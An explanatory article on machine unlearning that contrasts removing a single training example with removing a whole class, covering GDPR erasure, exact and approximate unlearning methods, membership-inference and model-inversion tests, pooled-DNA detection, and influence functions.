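# Sample-wise and class-wise unlearning: why the removal of one training example is hard to verify

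## What does it mean to remove one training example, and how does that differ from removing a class?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model. The resulting model should behave as it would have if it had never been trained on those data. Removing outliers may make a model more accurate, but most of the research is motivated by privacy, because people can ask an organisation to delete information about them and some of that information has been used to train models. Sample-wise unlearning removes individual items, such as one photograph, while class-wise unlearning removes everything with a given label, such as all the pictures of horses. The two tasks share most of their methods but require different results.

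### One photograph among 50,000

Suppose a company has trained an image classifier on 50,000 labelled pictures, 5,000 in each of ten classes. The training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images that many unlearning experiments use, has the same size and class split. One picture, labelled "horse", shows a rider on her horse, and the rider asks the company to remove the picture.

In Europe her request would rest on Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. Five exceptions cover such things as freedom of expression, scientific research and legal claims. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which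 brings together the national privacy regulators, describes erasure as one of the most frequently exercised data rights.

How far the right to erasure applies to a trained model is less settled. In *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a study that the EDPB commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, Shrishak (2025) takes erasure to require deleting both the data and their influence on the model. Lawyers and regulators disagree about what an organisation must do to delete that influence. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) contrast one legal analysis, which finds a basis in Article 17 for demanding that the model be retrained from scratch, with the position of the French regulator, the CNIL, that retraining costs so much that an organisation may in principle refuse. They also point out that the organisation has to examine the model itself, because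 a model may have retained nothing specific about a given training item.

Deleting the picture file does not change the classifier, because the picture has already influenced its training. The classifier is a neural network, a fixed arrangement of simple computing units with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights. The training program draws a small batch of pictures, say 32, and computes a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and draws the next batch. One pass through 50,000 pictures takes about 1,563 of these updates, and 80 passes take about 125,000. The rider's photograph is used directly in only 80 of them, once per pass. But each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the photograph has some effect,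 perhaps a very small one, on every update after its first appearance.

After training, the classifier uses only its weights, not the pictures. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) notes that deleting a record from a database may keep it out of future models but does not remove its influence on existing ones. The company also can't simply subtract the 80 updates. One method roughly does this by logging each batch's weight changes and later undoing those from batches that contained the unwanted data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, note that this method needs a lot of storage and does not easily remove a picture's effect on later updates, which would have been different without that picture.

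### What counts as success

The forget set contains the picture or pictures to remove, here one photograph, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data, here the other 49,999. The original model is the one the company has now. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so the photograph has no influence on it. The unlearned model is whatever an unlearning method produces from the original.

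We cannot test unlearning by checking whether the unlearned model has the same weights as the retrained one, because retraining does not produce one fixed set of weights. The initial weights and the order of the batches are random, and training often runs on many processors at once without strict coordination, which adds more randomness. If the company trained twice on the same 49,999 pictures, it would get two different sets of weights. Even a large numerical distance between the weights of two networks may mean little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that rearranging the units inside a network can make its weights look quite different without changing the function it computes.

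The usual definition therefore compares distributions of models, meaning the full range of models that a procedure can yield, with the probability of each. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, posed the problem of efficiently deleting individual data points from trained models, and *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) restates their criterion. Write D for the full training set, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. Let A be the randomised training procedure and U the unlearning method. Unlearning succeeds when

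U(A(D), D, F) has the same distribution as A(R).

On the left, the company trains on everything and then unlearns F, while on the right it trains without F from the start. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially the same definition, in which training on a point and then unlearning it must give the same distribution of models as never training on it.

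Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the company retrains a hundred times without the rider's photograph, and the resulting classifiers label it "horse" with probabilities between 0.60 and 0.95. An unlearned model that gives 0.80 is consistent with those results. But if the company also repeats the unlearning a hundred times and gets about 0.99 in every run, the procedure has failed, even though all the unlearned models label the picture correctly, as the retrained ones do. A procedure that gave exactly 0.80 every time would also fail, because retraining produces a spread of probabilities.

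So the definition describes a procedure, and no single model can satisfy or violate it alone. Bourtoule and colleagues stress that training on the same data can produce different weights, and that training on different data can produce the same weights. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the distributional definition but then describes it as equivalent to a weaker condition, that the unlearned model be one that retraining could have produced. A method that always returned the same such model would meet this condition and still fail to match the distribution of retrained models.

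Shrishak raises the more basic doubt that being indistinguishable from a retrained model may be the wrong target, since retraining gives a different model each time. Comparing distributions partly addresses this by making that variation part of the target. But estimating the two distributions requires training and unlearning many times, and the reason to use unlearning was to avoid retraining even once.

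### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning meets the definition in full. Retraining from scratch does so trivially. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method, SISA, which works by limiting in advance how far any one example's influence can spread. In the running example it would go as follows:

1. The company divides the 50,000 pictures into 20 separate groups, or shards, of 2,500 and trains a separate model on each. The classifier's answer is a vote among the 20 models.
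2. Within each shard it feeds in the pictures in 50 slices of 50, and it saves the weights before adding each new slice.
3. When the rider's request arrives, the company finds the one shard that holds the photograph, goes back to the weights saved before its slice, and retrains from there without it. The other 19 models stay as they are.

With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchase records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On a harder image task, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast and lost about 19 points, though starting from an already trained network recovered most of the lost accuracy. The company also has to adopt SISA before it trains the model. The standard of comparison is a SISA model trained without the photograph, which is different from an ordinary single network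 trained without it.

Approximate unlearning, which Hayes and colleagues call inexact, adjusts an existing model. The method may continue training on the retain set for a while, in the hope that the influence of the forget set fades, or it may run training in reverse on the forget set to raise the loss there. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, distinguish strong unlearning, where the weights of the unlearned and retrained models have nearly the same distribution, from weak unlearning, where only the final outputs do. Weak unlearning is easier to achieve, but traces of the forget set may remain inside the network. Some approximate methods come with a proven bound on the remaining difference, but Hayes and colleagues find that these methods do not scale to large networks. The evidence for most other methods is experimental, so its strength depends on the quality of the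 tests.

### Three kinds of deletion request

Those experiments do not all remove the same sort of data. Wang and colleagues use three kinds of request, and most other studies use some version of them:

| Request | What Wang and colleagues remove | What stays in the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 500 examples, whatever their class | Most of every class |
| Part of a class | 10% of the examples in one class | The other 90% of that class |
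| A whole class | Every example in one class | Nothing from that class |

Random and partial-class requests are both sample-wise, since similar examples stay behind. In the running example, a request for 500 random pictures and a request for 10% of the horses each remove 1% of the training data, but the partial-class request removes it all from a single class. Only the whole-class request leaves no horses in the retain set.

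A correct result looks different for a class than for a single example. Both requests have the same goal by definition, which is to match retraining, but they differ in how far the retrained model is from the original. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes class-level unlearning as the more demanding goal, because the model must lose its ability to predict an entire category while it keeps the others. A classifier retrained without any horses cannot sensibly answer "horse", but one retrained without only the rider's photograph still has 4,999 other horse pictures to learn from and will quite likely label hers correctly. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *When unlearning is free* (2025) reports 0% accuracy on the forget set after the removal of a whole class, but accuracy above zero after sample-wise removal. Accuracy should not drop to zero in the sample-wise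 case, because a method that made the classifier get the rider's photograph wrong might well have moved it further from the retrained model.

These experiments differ from real requests in two ways. The first is size, since sample-wise studies rarely remove just one example. Hayes and colleagues remove 200 random examples from a single class. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) removes either a random 10% of the data or 100 examples from one class, and *CoUn* (2025) also removes a random 10% in one of its comparisons. In the running example, 10% would be 5,000 pictures, as many as a whole class. Studies use larger forget sets partly because some approximate methods perform much worse on small ones, according to Hayes and colleagues. Good results on hundreds or thousands of examples are therefore weak evidence about how well a method removes one.

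The other mismatch is that the law is framed in terms of people, while a training set is organised by examples and labels. One person's data may be a single picture or many pictures across several classes. Shrishak notes that in some face-recognition systems each person is a separate class, so one person's request is a request to remove a whole class.

### Testing whether an example is forgotten

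The word "distribution" has two easily confused uses in this field. Scoring one model on all 5,000 horse pictures gives a distribution over examples, which class accuracy or any other average over a forget set summarizes. The definition of unlearning concerns a distribution over trained models, which comes from repeating the training many times and recording each model's output for the same picture. Agreement on the average over examples does not guarantee agreement on any particular example. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, estimated both distributions and found that leading approximate methods can come close to retraining on dataset averages while remaining far from it on individual examples.

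The most common tool for looking at individual examples is membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in its training data. This can work because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Hayes and colleagues describe the version for unlearning as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set and tosses a coin. Depending on the coin, the challenger gives the tester either an example from the forget set or one that was never in training, along with the unlearned model. The tester has to guess which kind of example it is. If the unlearned and retrained models have identical distributions, no tester can do better than chance. But a chance-level result doesn't prove that the distributions are identical, because the test may be poor. The strongest tests, which build a separate rule for each example, can succeed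 where simpler ones fail.

Most tests give each example a score, and two numbers summarise how well the scores separate forgotten examples from unseen ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten example scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, or TPR at 1% FPR, is the share of forgotten examples that the test correctly flags when it wrongly flags only 1% of the unseen ones, so guessing would score 1%.

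AUC and TPR at 1% FPR can give very different impressions of the same result. Suppose an unlearning method is tested on 1,000 forgotten and 1,000 unseen examples. If 50 of the forgotten examples still carry an obvious trace and score above everything else, while the other 950 look just like the unseen ones, the AUC is 52.5%, which looks like near-perfect forgetting. The TPR at 1% FPR is about 6%, six times what guessing would give, and about 50 of the 60 forgotten examples it counts are ones the method failed to remove.

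Whether to prefer the AUC or the TPR depends partly on which examples the tester counts as positives. Wang and colleagues argue for the AUC when every example in the original training set needs a correct verdict. They count the retained examples as positives, so a high TPR may only mean that the test recognises many pictures that were supposed to stay. Hayes and colleagues count the forgotten examples as positives, so this objection doesn't apply. The TPR is then more useful for someone in the rider's position, because an average over the whole forget set can look fine while her photograph is among the fifty.

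## Why is the removal of a whole class easy to see?

A model retrained without a class stops giving that class's label, while a model retrained without a few examples gives almost all the same answers as before. This difference comes from how a classifier learns its labels. For each picture, the company's classifier computes ten scores, one per class, and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Each training picture then pushes every score in proportion to an error, which is the probability the model gave that class minus the correct value (1 for the true class and 0 for the other nine). A picture of a horse therefore pushes the horse score up, and a picture of any other class pushes it down.

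If the company retrains the model without any pictures of horses but keeps all ten outputs, nothing in the training raises the horse score. By the end, that score is far below the others, even for pictures of horses, so the model does not output "horse".

If only the rider's photograph is missing from the training data, the remaining horse photographs still raise the score. Retraining used neither her photograph nor the test set, the pictures researchers hold back to measure accuracy on new data. So if the forget set is a random draw from the training data, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on the test set.

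### Accuracy after a correct deletion

Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, compared 23 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and retrained the classifier in each setting as a reference:

| Forget set | Original model's accuracy on it | Retrained model's accuracy on it | Retrained model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random pictures | 100.00% | 90.10% | 92.93% |
| 1,000 pictures from one class | 100.00% | 93.40% | 93.03% |
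| All 5,000 pictures of that class | 100.00% | 0.00% | 84.15% |

The original model's test accuracy was 93.24%. The fall to 84.15% comes almost entirely from the removed class, which makes up a tenth of the test set. If the model gets all of those pictures wrong, an overall accuracy of 84.15% means an accuracy of about 93.5% on the other nine classes.

Accuracy on the random forget set was 2.8 points below test accuracy, a larger gap than one would expect for 1,000 random pictures. The gap doesn't seem to be a general effect. In the doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 and found that retrained models averaged 94.49% on the removed pictures and 94.33% on the test set.

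A failed deletion is therefore easiest to detect from accuracy when the request covers a whole class. A method that does nothing leaves accuracy on the forget set at 100%. That is 100 points above the retrained model's accuracy for a whole class, but only 9.9 points above it for random pictures and 6.6 for part of a class. Second-order, one of the methods that Li and colleagues tested, left accuracy at 100% in all three settings. The failure is obvious for the whole class, but in the other two settings the model looks only slightly more accurate than it should be.

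If only the rider's photograph is deleted, accuracy on it is a single right or wrong answer. Suppose retrained models label 93% of such pictures correctly, and a model that still carries the photograph's influence labels practically all of them correctly. The answer "horse" is then only about 1.08 times as likely after a failed deletion as after a correct one. A wrong answer would be better evidence of a change, but correct retraining would produce one only 7% of the time. By contrast, anyone can check whether the classifier has lost the whole horse class by showing it a handful of new horse pictures, without any of the deleted ones.

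### The same tests on three kinds of deletion

Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer, so a test that also uses the model's confidence might do better. Wang and colleagues ran the same set of membership tests after each of their three kinds of deletion. They trained classifiers on 30,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and retrained them on the data that remained after each request. Every deletion was therefore exact, so the results show how visible a correct deletion is.

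Their AUC measures how well a test separates the pictures that stayed in the training set, which should score higher, from the ones that the deletion removed. In the simplest test, EMIA-P, a higher score means a lower loss. A high AUC here means that the retrained model responds differently to the pictures it was trained on than to the pictures it never saw, which is not a sign of failure.

This comparison differs from the one in the membership game, where a correct deletion gives 50%. The two can give different results on the same retrained models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny reports that after a random 10% of CIFAR-10 was removed, a membership test called RMIA had an AUC of 50.00% for distinguishing removed pictures from test pictures, and 64.17% for distinguishing retained pictures from test pictures.

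The table gives the AUC that Wang and colleagues found with EMIA-P and with online LiRA, a more elaborate test that builds a separate rule for each example. The CIFAR-100 dataset is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of ten.

| Removed | CIFAR-10, EMIA-P | CIFAR-10, online LiRA | CIFAR-100, EMIA-P | CIFAR-100, online LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random examples | 63.22% | 63.41% | 80.51% | 87.92% |
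| A tenth of one class | 60.55% | 63.45% | 79.09% | 87.60% |
| A whole class | 100.00% | 71.07% | 100.00% | 95.68% |

When a whole class was removed, practically every removed picture had a higher loss than every retained one. Removing a tenth of a class was no easier to see than removing random pictures. So it matters little whether the removed examples share a label, as long as most of the class stays in the retain set. The pattern was the same on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, where EMIA-P's AUC was 68.20% for random examples, 68.91% for a tenth of a class and 100.00% for a whole class.

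The results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ in the first two rows because the models generalise better on CIFAR-10. All of them fit their training data almost perfectly, but test accuracy was 94% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100. The worse a model does on pictures it has not seen, the more the removed pictures stand out from the retained ones, so a correct sample-wise deletion is hardest to see in the models that generalise best. Wang and colleagues point out that this relation disappears after a class deletion, because a model cannot generalise to a class it was not trained on.

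Even the removal of a whole class is easy to see only with a suitable test. On the easiest task, online LiRA did much worse than a plain loss test. LiRA compares how probable the model's output would be if the example had been in training with how probable it would be if it had not. To estimate the second probability, a tester trains shadow models, which are stand-ins that show how a model behaves without the example. Wang and colleagues gave each method a single shadow model, to keep computation below that of retraining, and its training data included other pictures of the deleted class. If that class was horses, the shadow model showed how a model trained on other horses responds to an unfamiliar one. A model trained on no horses gives an output far below what LiRA predicts in either case, and probability estimates for such extreme outputs can favour the wrong case. This probably explains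 LiRA's poor result, though Wang and colleagues do not test the explanation.

### Recognising the class without detecting its members

An AUC of 100% for a class deletion is weaker evidence about the individual pictures than it seems. A membership test is supposed to compare examples of the same kind that differ only in whether the model was trained on them. If the forget set is every horse and the comparison set contains no horses, the tester can answer "forgotten" whenever the picture shows a horse, without consulting the model. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) left whole-class deletion out of their experiments in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* for this reason, noting that such "blind" attacks would beat any targeted one in this setting. Their "Class" setting is a sample-wise one that uses 600 random pictures from a single class.

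A fairer test would compare the deleted horse pictures with new ones. A model retrained without horses was trained on neither group, so its losses on both should be similar and the AUC should return to 50%. The loss test shows that the model can no longer recognize the class, but not which horse pictures were once in the training set.

Model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct training data from a model, have a similar limit. In the usual version, the attacker starts from a blank or random image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the probability that the model gives to a chosen label. The resulting image shows what the model most strongly associates with that label. If the attack produces a horse-like image before the horse class is deleted but not afterwards, that is evidence that the class is gone. Naderloui and colleagues describe such attacks as particularly effective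 against class-level unlearning, and other researchers have used them to check it.

The procedure targets a label, though, and all 5,000 horse pictures helped shape what the model associates with "horse", so removing the rider's photograph would leave the reconstruction almost unchanged. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, conclude that model inversion can verify the deletion of a class but not of an individual example, because it recovers only a class-level representation. They propose a different reconstruction method that uses the model's weights and aims to recover actual training examples. Model inversion's limit matters less in the face-recognition systems that Shrishak mentions, where each person is a class. The reconstruction there shows one person's face, but still doesn't show whether any particular photograph was in the training set.

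### Class deletions that look complete

Exact retraining makes a class deletion obvious, but approximate methods do not always come close to retraining. Wang and colleagues tested seven of them on whole-class requests, using a score of their own that runs from 0, when the model responds to an example as it would to new data, to 1, when it fits the example as closely as the original model did. They ran each method 100 times, on ten classes with ten random seeds, and treated an average score above 0.1 on the deleted class as a sign of incomplete removal. These are the average scores on the deleted classes, where Purchase is a set of shopping records:

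| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fisher Forgetting | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| SSD | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| L-Codec | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Forsaken | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

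On CIFAR-100, five of the seven methods left high scores. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, left high scores on all four datasets. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the retain set, did well on two datasets and badly on the other two. Wang and colleagues chose the 0.1 threshold by hand, but most of the failing scores are so far above it that a somewhat different threshold would give much the same results.

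Only Fisher Forgetting and SSD stayed close to retraining throughout, and even these results may not hold in other experiments. Fisher Forgetting adds noise to the weights to erase information about the forget set. When Li and colleagues used it to remove a class from CIFAR-10, accuracy on that class stayed 51 points above the retrained model's, and test accuracy fell from 83.82% to 58.20%. They suspect that the method is very sensitive to its settings. The two groups also implemented it differently.

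SSD weakens the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. When Li and colleagues used it to remove a whole class, the result was very close to that of retraining, with 0% accuracy on the forget set and 83.81% on the test set. But when they used it to remove only 1,000 of the 5,000 pictures in that class, accuracy on the forget set again fell to 0%, while the retrained model scored 93.40%. Test accuracy fell to 82.37%, slightly below what would be expected if the model had lost the entire class. A company that chose SSD for its results on whole classes could end up removing the influence of every horse picture when the rider had asked it to remove only one.

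A method can also match retraining on accuracy and still leave traces of the class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny looked at what retrained models do with pictures from the missing class, and found that they do not spread their answers evenly over the remaining labels. A model retrained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles calls most automobiles trucks. An unlearned model should do the same, so he built a test around the class nearest to the deleted one:

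1. Take test pictures from the remaining classes and record the truck score that the model gives each of them.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell trucks from everything else using that score alone.
3. Apply the classifier to test pictures of automobiles and count how many it takes for trucks.

The figure was 89.6% for retrained models, but 5.2% for SalUn and 8.8% for SCRUB, two recent unlearning methods. The gap was similar on CIFAR-100 when the removed class was beavers and the nearest class was shrews, with 75.0% for retraining, 4.0% for SalUn and 6.7% for SCRUB. Yet when Li and colleagues used SCRUB to remove a different CIFAR-10 class, the resulting model had 0% accuracy on that class, the same as the retrained model, and its test accuracy was within a percentage point of the retrained model's.

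A likely explanation is that the original model used the automobile pictures to learn both when to answer "automobile" and when not to answer "truck". Suppressing the automobile output undoes only the first. A model that had never seen an automobile would have had no examples from which to learn that automobiles are not trucks.

The thesis also proposes an unlearning method designed to copy this behaviour, so the test is biased towards that method. The method reached 82.1% on CIFAR-10. Plain fine-tuning came second with 75.7%, although it failed on CIFAR-10 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Even for the easier task of removing a class, the ranking of methods depends on which part of the retrained model's behaviour the tester compares.

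## How large a trace does one example leave in a model?

Retraining without the rider's photograph gives almost the same classifier because the photograph was only one of 50,000. We can see how small the difference is with a much simpler model, the average of a set of vectors (lists of numbers). An average has no layers or random starting weights, but removing one example, thousands of random examples or a whole class still affects it in very different ways.

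### Removing points from an average

Suppose each of n examples is a vector z of d numbers, and the model is their average, m. If the company removes example k and averages the rest, the new average is

m − (z_k − m) / (n − 1).

Removing one of n points moves their average away from that point by 1/(n − 1) of the distance between the two. In any one coordinate, a typical point lies about one standard deviation from the average, so with n = 50,000, removing it shifts the average in that coordinate by about 0.00002 standard deviations.

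If the company removes 5,000 points, the average moves by 5,000/45,000, or one ninth, of the distance between the removed points' average and the overall average. For 5,000 random points, this distance is only about 0.013 standard deviations, because deviations above and below the overall average mostly cancel. The average therefore shifts by about 0.0015 standard deviations. The members of a class deviate in the same direction, so their deviations do not cancel, and removing a class of 5,000 points shifts the average by one ninth of the distance between the class average and the overall average.

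We can compare these shifts with sampling noise, which is how much the average would vary between new sets of 50,000 points from the same source. In one coordinate, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045, times that of a single point.

| Removed from 50,000 points | Shift in one coordinate, in standard deviations | Shift divided by sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| One typical point | 0.00002 | 0.0045 |
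| 5,000 random points | 0.0015 | 0.33 |
| A class of 5,000 whose mean is one standard deviation away | 0.11 | 25 |

In this example, removing the class has about 75 times the effect of removing the same number of random points. It is also the only one of the three changes large enough to distinguish from the noise in a single coordinate.

Sampling noise matters only to someone who doesn't know the other pictures. The company has all of them, so it can recompute the average without the photograph and check that the result matches exactly. An outsider sees only the average and has to allow that a slightly different set of pictures produced it.

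### Testing for a single point

An outsider can do much better by combining many coordinates. Suppose the tester has the published average m and the photograph z, and also knows the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of each coordinate in the wider population of pictures. If the photograph was not in the data, m_j differs from μ_j only by sampling noise of about σ_j/√n. If it was, m_j also has a small push of (z_j − μ_j)/n towards the photograph. The tester adds up the evidence for such a push:

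S = sum over j of (z_j − μ_j)(m_j − μ_j) / σ_j²

A term is positive when the average and the photograph deviate from the population mean in the same direction. Let Δ be the photograph's standardised distance from the population mean, known as the Mahalanobis distance, where

Δ² = sum over j of (z_j − μ_j)² / σ_j².

Without the photograph, S is zero on average. With it, S is Δ²/n on average. The standard deviation of S is about Δ/√n in both cases, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

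(Δ²/n) / (Δ/√n) = Δ/√n.

A typical point is about one standard deviation from the mean in each coordinate, so Δ² is about d and the ratio is about √(d/n). The ratio grows with d because the signal is proportional to d and the noise only to √d.

Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, prove that no test can do better than this one when n and d are both large and the coordinates are independent. They also give its detection rate. If the test may wrongly flag a share α of the averages that did not include the point, it correctly flags a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + Δ/√n) of those that did, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a typical point among 50,000, this gives:

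| Independent numbers in the average (d) | Signal-to-noise ratio | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 50.1% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.1 | 52.8% | 1.3% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 76.0% | 9.2% |
| 500,000 | 3.2 | 98.7% | 79.8% |
| 5,000,000 | 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The effect of a typical training example is therefore almost undetectable in a single summary number, such as the accuracy on a class. With half a million independent numbers, it can be detected most of the time, even though the example shifts each number by only 0.00002 standard deviations.

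Unusual points are easier to detect. A point twice as far from the mean as a typical one has twice the signal-to-noise ratio, the same gain the tester would get from four times as many coordinates. Azize and Basu checked this on simulated data for 1,000 people, each with 5,000 yes-or-no attributes. A target with the rarer value of every attribute was the easiest to detect, and one with all the more common values was the hardest. Even for the hardest target, the measured detection rates closely followed the formula.

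They also worked out what happens when the tester looks for one point but the data contain a similar one instead. The signal-to-noise ratio is then that of the point present, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two points' standardised deviations from the mean. Suppose the training set also has a second photograph of the rider, taken moments later, and the cosine is 0.9. After the company correctly removes the first photograph, a test for it will still find about 90% of the original signal, so a positive result would not show that the deletion had failed.

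### Finding one person in pooled DNA

The best-known demonstration of this effect comes from genetics. A SNP is a position in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. The frequency of each variant in a group is an average over the group's members, so a list of frequencies for thousands of SNPs is an average vector. Geneticists had assumed that no individual could be identified from such a list.

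*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that one person's DNA can be detected in a mixture from many people. At each SNP, a position where DNA varies between people, the test measured whether a person's genotype was closer to the frequency in the mixture or to the frequency in a reference population. It then added up the differences over all the SNPs. In mixtures of more than 40 people, it identified every contributor without a false positive, including people who had supplied only 0.15% to 0.25% of the DNA. Contributors' parents scored between contributors and unrelated people. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded by restricting access to frequency data from genetic studies.

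Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues, in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, then studied the power of such tests to advise geneticists on safely releasing a limited number of SNPs. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, found that detection depends on the number of independent SNPs divided by the number of people, the same d/n as above. Detecting 80% of members with a 5% false positive rate takes a ratio of about 6, and detecting 99% with a rate of one in a million takes about 50. An average over 50,000 points would need to contain 300,000 and 2.5 million independent numbers, respectively, to reach those ratios.

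The tester also needs to know precisely what the average would be without the person. Visscher and Hill simulated groups of 10,000 people with 50,000 SNPs and a 5% false positive rate. Their test detected 71% of members with the exact population frequencies, but only 48% with frequencies estimated from a reference sample of 10,000 people. With a reference sample of 100, it detected 8%, barely more than the 5% expected from guessing.

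A weaker test can succeed with much less knowledge if it has enough numbers to combine. Dwork, Smith and colleagues' *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* describes one that needs only a single reference person and still works when the published averages are somewhat inaccurate. It compares how well the averages match the target with how well they match the reference person. However, d has to grow with n² instead of n, which means on the order of 2.5 billion numbers for 50,000 points. The basic guarantee is only that the test will trace at least one member of the dataset.

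A poor reference sample can also produce false positives. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) found that the scores of people outside the mixture depend heavily on the test's assumptions, which makes it hard to set a threshold. In one of Visscher and Hill's simulations, with 1,000 people in the mixture and 100 in the reference sample, the original test by Homer and colleagues flagged 99.4% of non-members, while Visscher and Hill's own test flagged 6.5%. The small reference sample gave noisier frequencies, so under the original test almost everyone looked closer to the mixture than to the reference sample. In unlearning, models trained without the example serve as the reference sample, and a tester who has too few of them, or the wrong kind, can make the same mistake.

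The requirement that the numbers be independent is also hard to meet. People inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so although the arrays of the time measured half a million SNPs, Visscher and Hill estimated that the human genome has only about 50,000 independent ones. A classifier's answers are correlated too. If it is slightly too confident about one picture of a rider, it is probably too confident about similar pictures. A tester who runs a classifier on a million pictures therefore gets far fewer than a million independent pieces of evidence, and there is no simple way to count them.

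### Estimating the effect on a neural network

A single training step does resemble an average, because it uses the average of the gradients (the directions in which the loss rises fastest) of the pictures in a batch. Azize and Basu point out that their analysis applies to the steps of a noisy form of training if the tester can see the weights before and after each one. In the running example, n would then be 32 instead of 50,000, so one picture's trace would be far easier to find. But someone who has only the finished classifier sees the result of 125,000 steps, and later steps may have amplified or erased the effects of earlier ones.

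The classical estimate of the effect on the final weights is the influence function. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on example i when the weights are θ, and suppose that training finds the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over all n examples. The derivation has three steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Removing example k takes ℓ_k/n out of the average. At the old weights, this leaves a gradient of −(1/n)∇ℓ_k, where ∇ℓ_k is the gradient of the example's own loss.
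3. The weights have to move until the gradient is zero again. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, gives the change in gradient for a small move, so its inverse gives the move needed for a given change in gradient.

The estimated change in the weights is therefore

θ_without k − θ* ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(θ*).

The average m of n vectors is a special case, since it minimises half the squared distance to the points. For this loss, H is the identity matrix and the gradient for point k is m − z_k, so the formula gives a shift of (m − z_k)/n, almost exactly the true shift.

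For other models, the inverse Hessian makes the effect depend on the curvature of the loss. Curvature is low where the rest of the data barely constrain a weight, and there one example can have a large effect. If the example's gradient for a weight is 2 and the curvature is 0.5, removing the example from a training set of 50,000 moves the weight by 2/(0.5 × 50,000), or 0.00008. With a curvature of 0.001, the weight moves by 0.04, 500 times as far.

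Neural networks generally violate the assumptions behind this calculation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) notes that the standard derivation needs a loss with a single minimum and a training procedure that finds it. But training usually stops before a network reaches a minimum, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) points out, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions. If a direction is completely flat, its curvature is zero and the inverse does not exist.

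The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature, but the size of the constant can determine the answer. In the example above, adding 0.01 to the curvature of 0.001 reduces the estimated shift from 0.04 to 0.0036. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) credits Bae and colleagues with showing that practical influence calculations can track roughly how the model would respond if it had to stay close to its current weights, rather than the effect of retraining without the example.

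The formula also ignores how the model reached its final weights. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) observes that applying it to a particular training run amounts to assuming that the weights and the Hessian stay the same throughout the run. Unrolled differentiation avoids this assumption by tracking the example's effect from step to step. At each update, the curvature of the current batch stretches or shrinks the effect accumulated so far, and an update that uses the example adds to it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that this tends to work better than influence functions but takes more computation.

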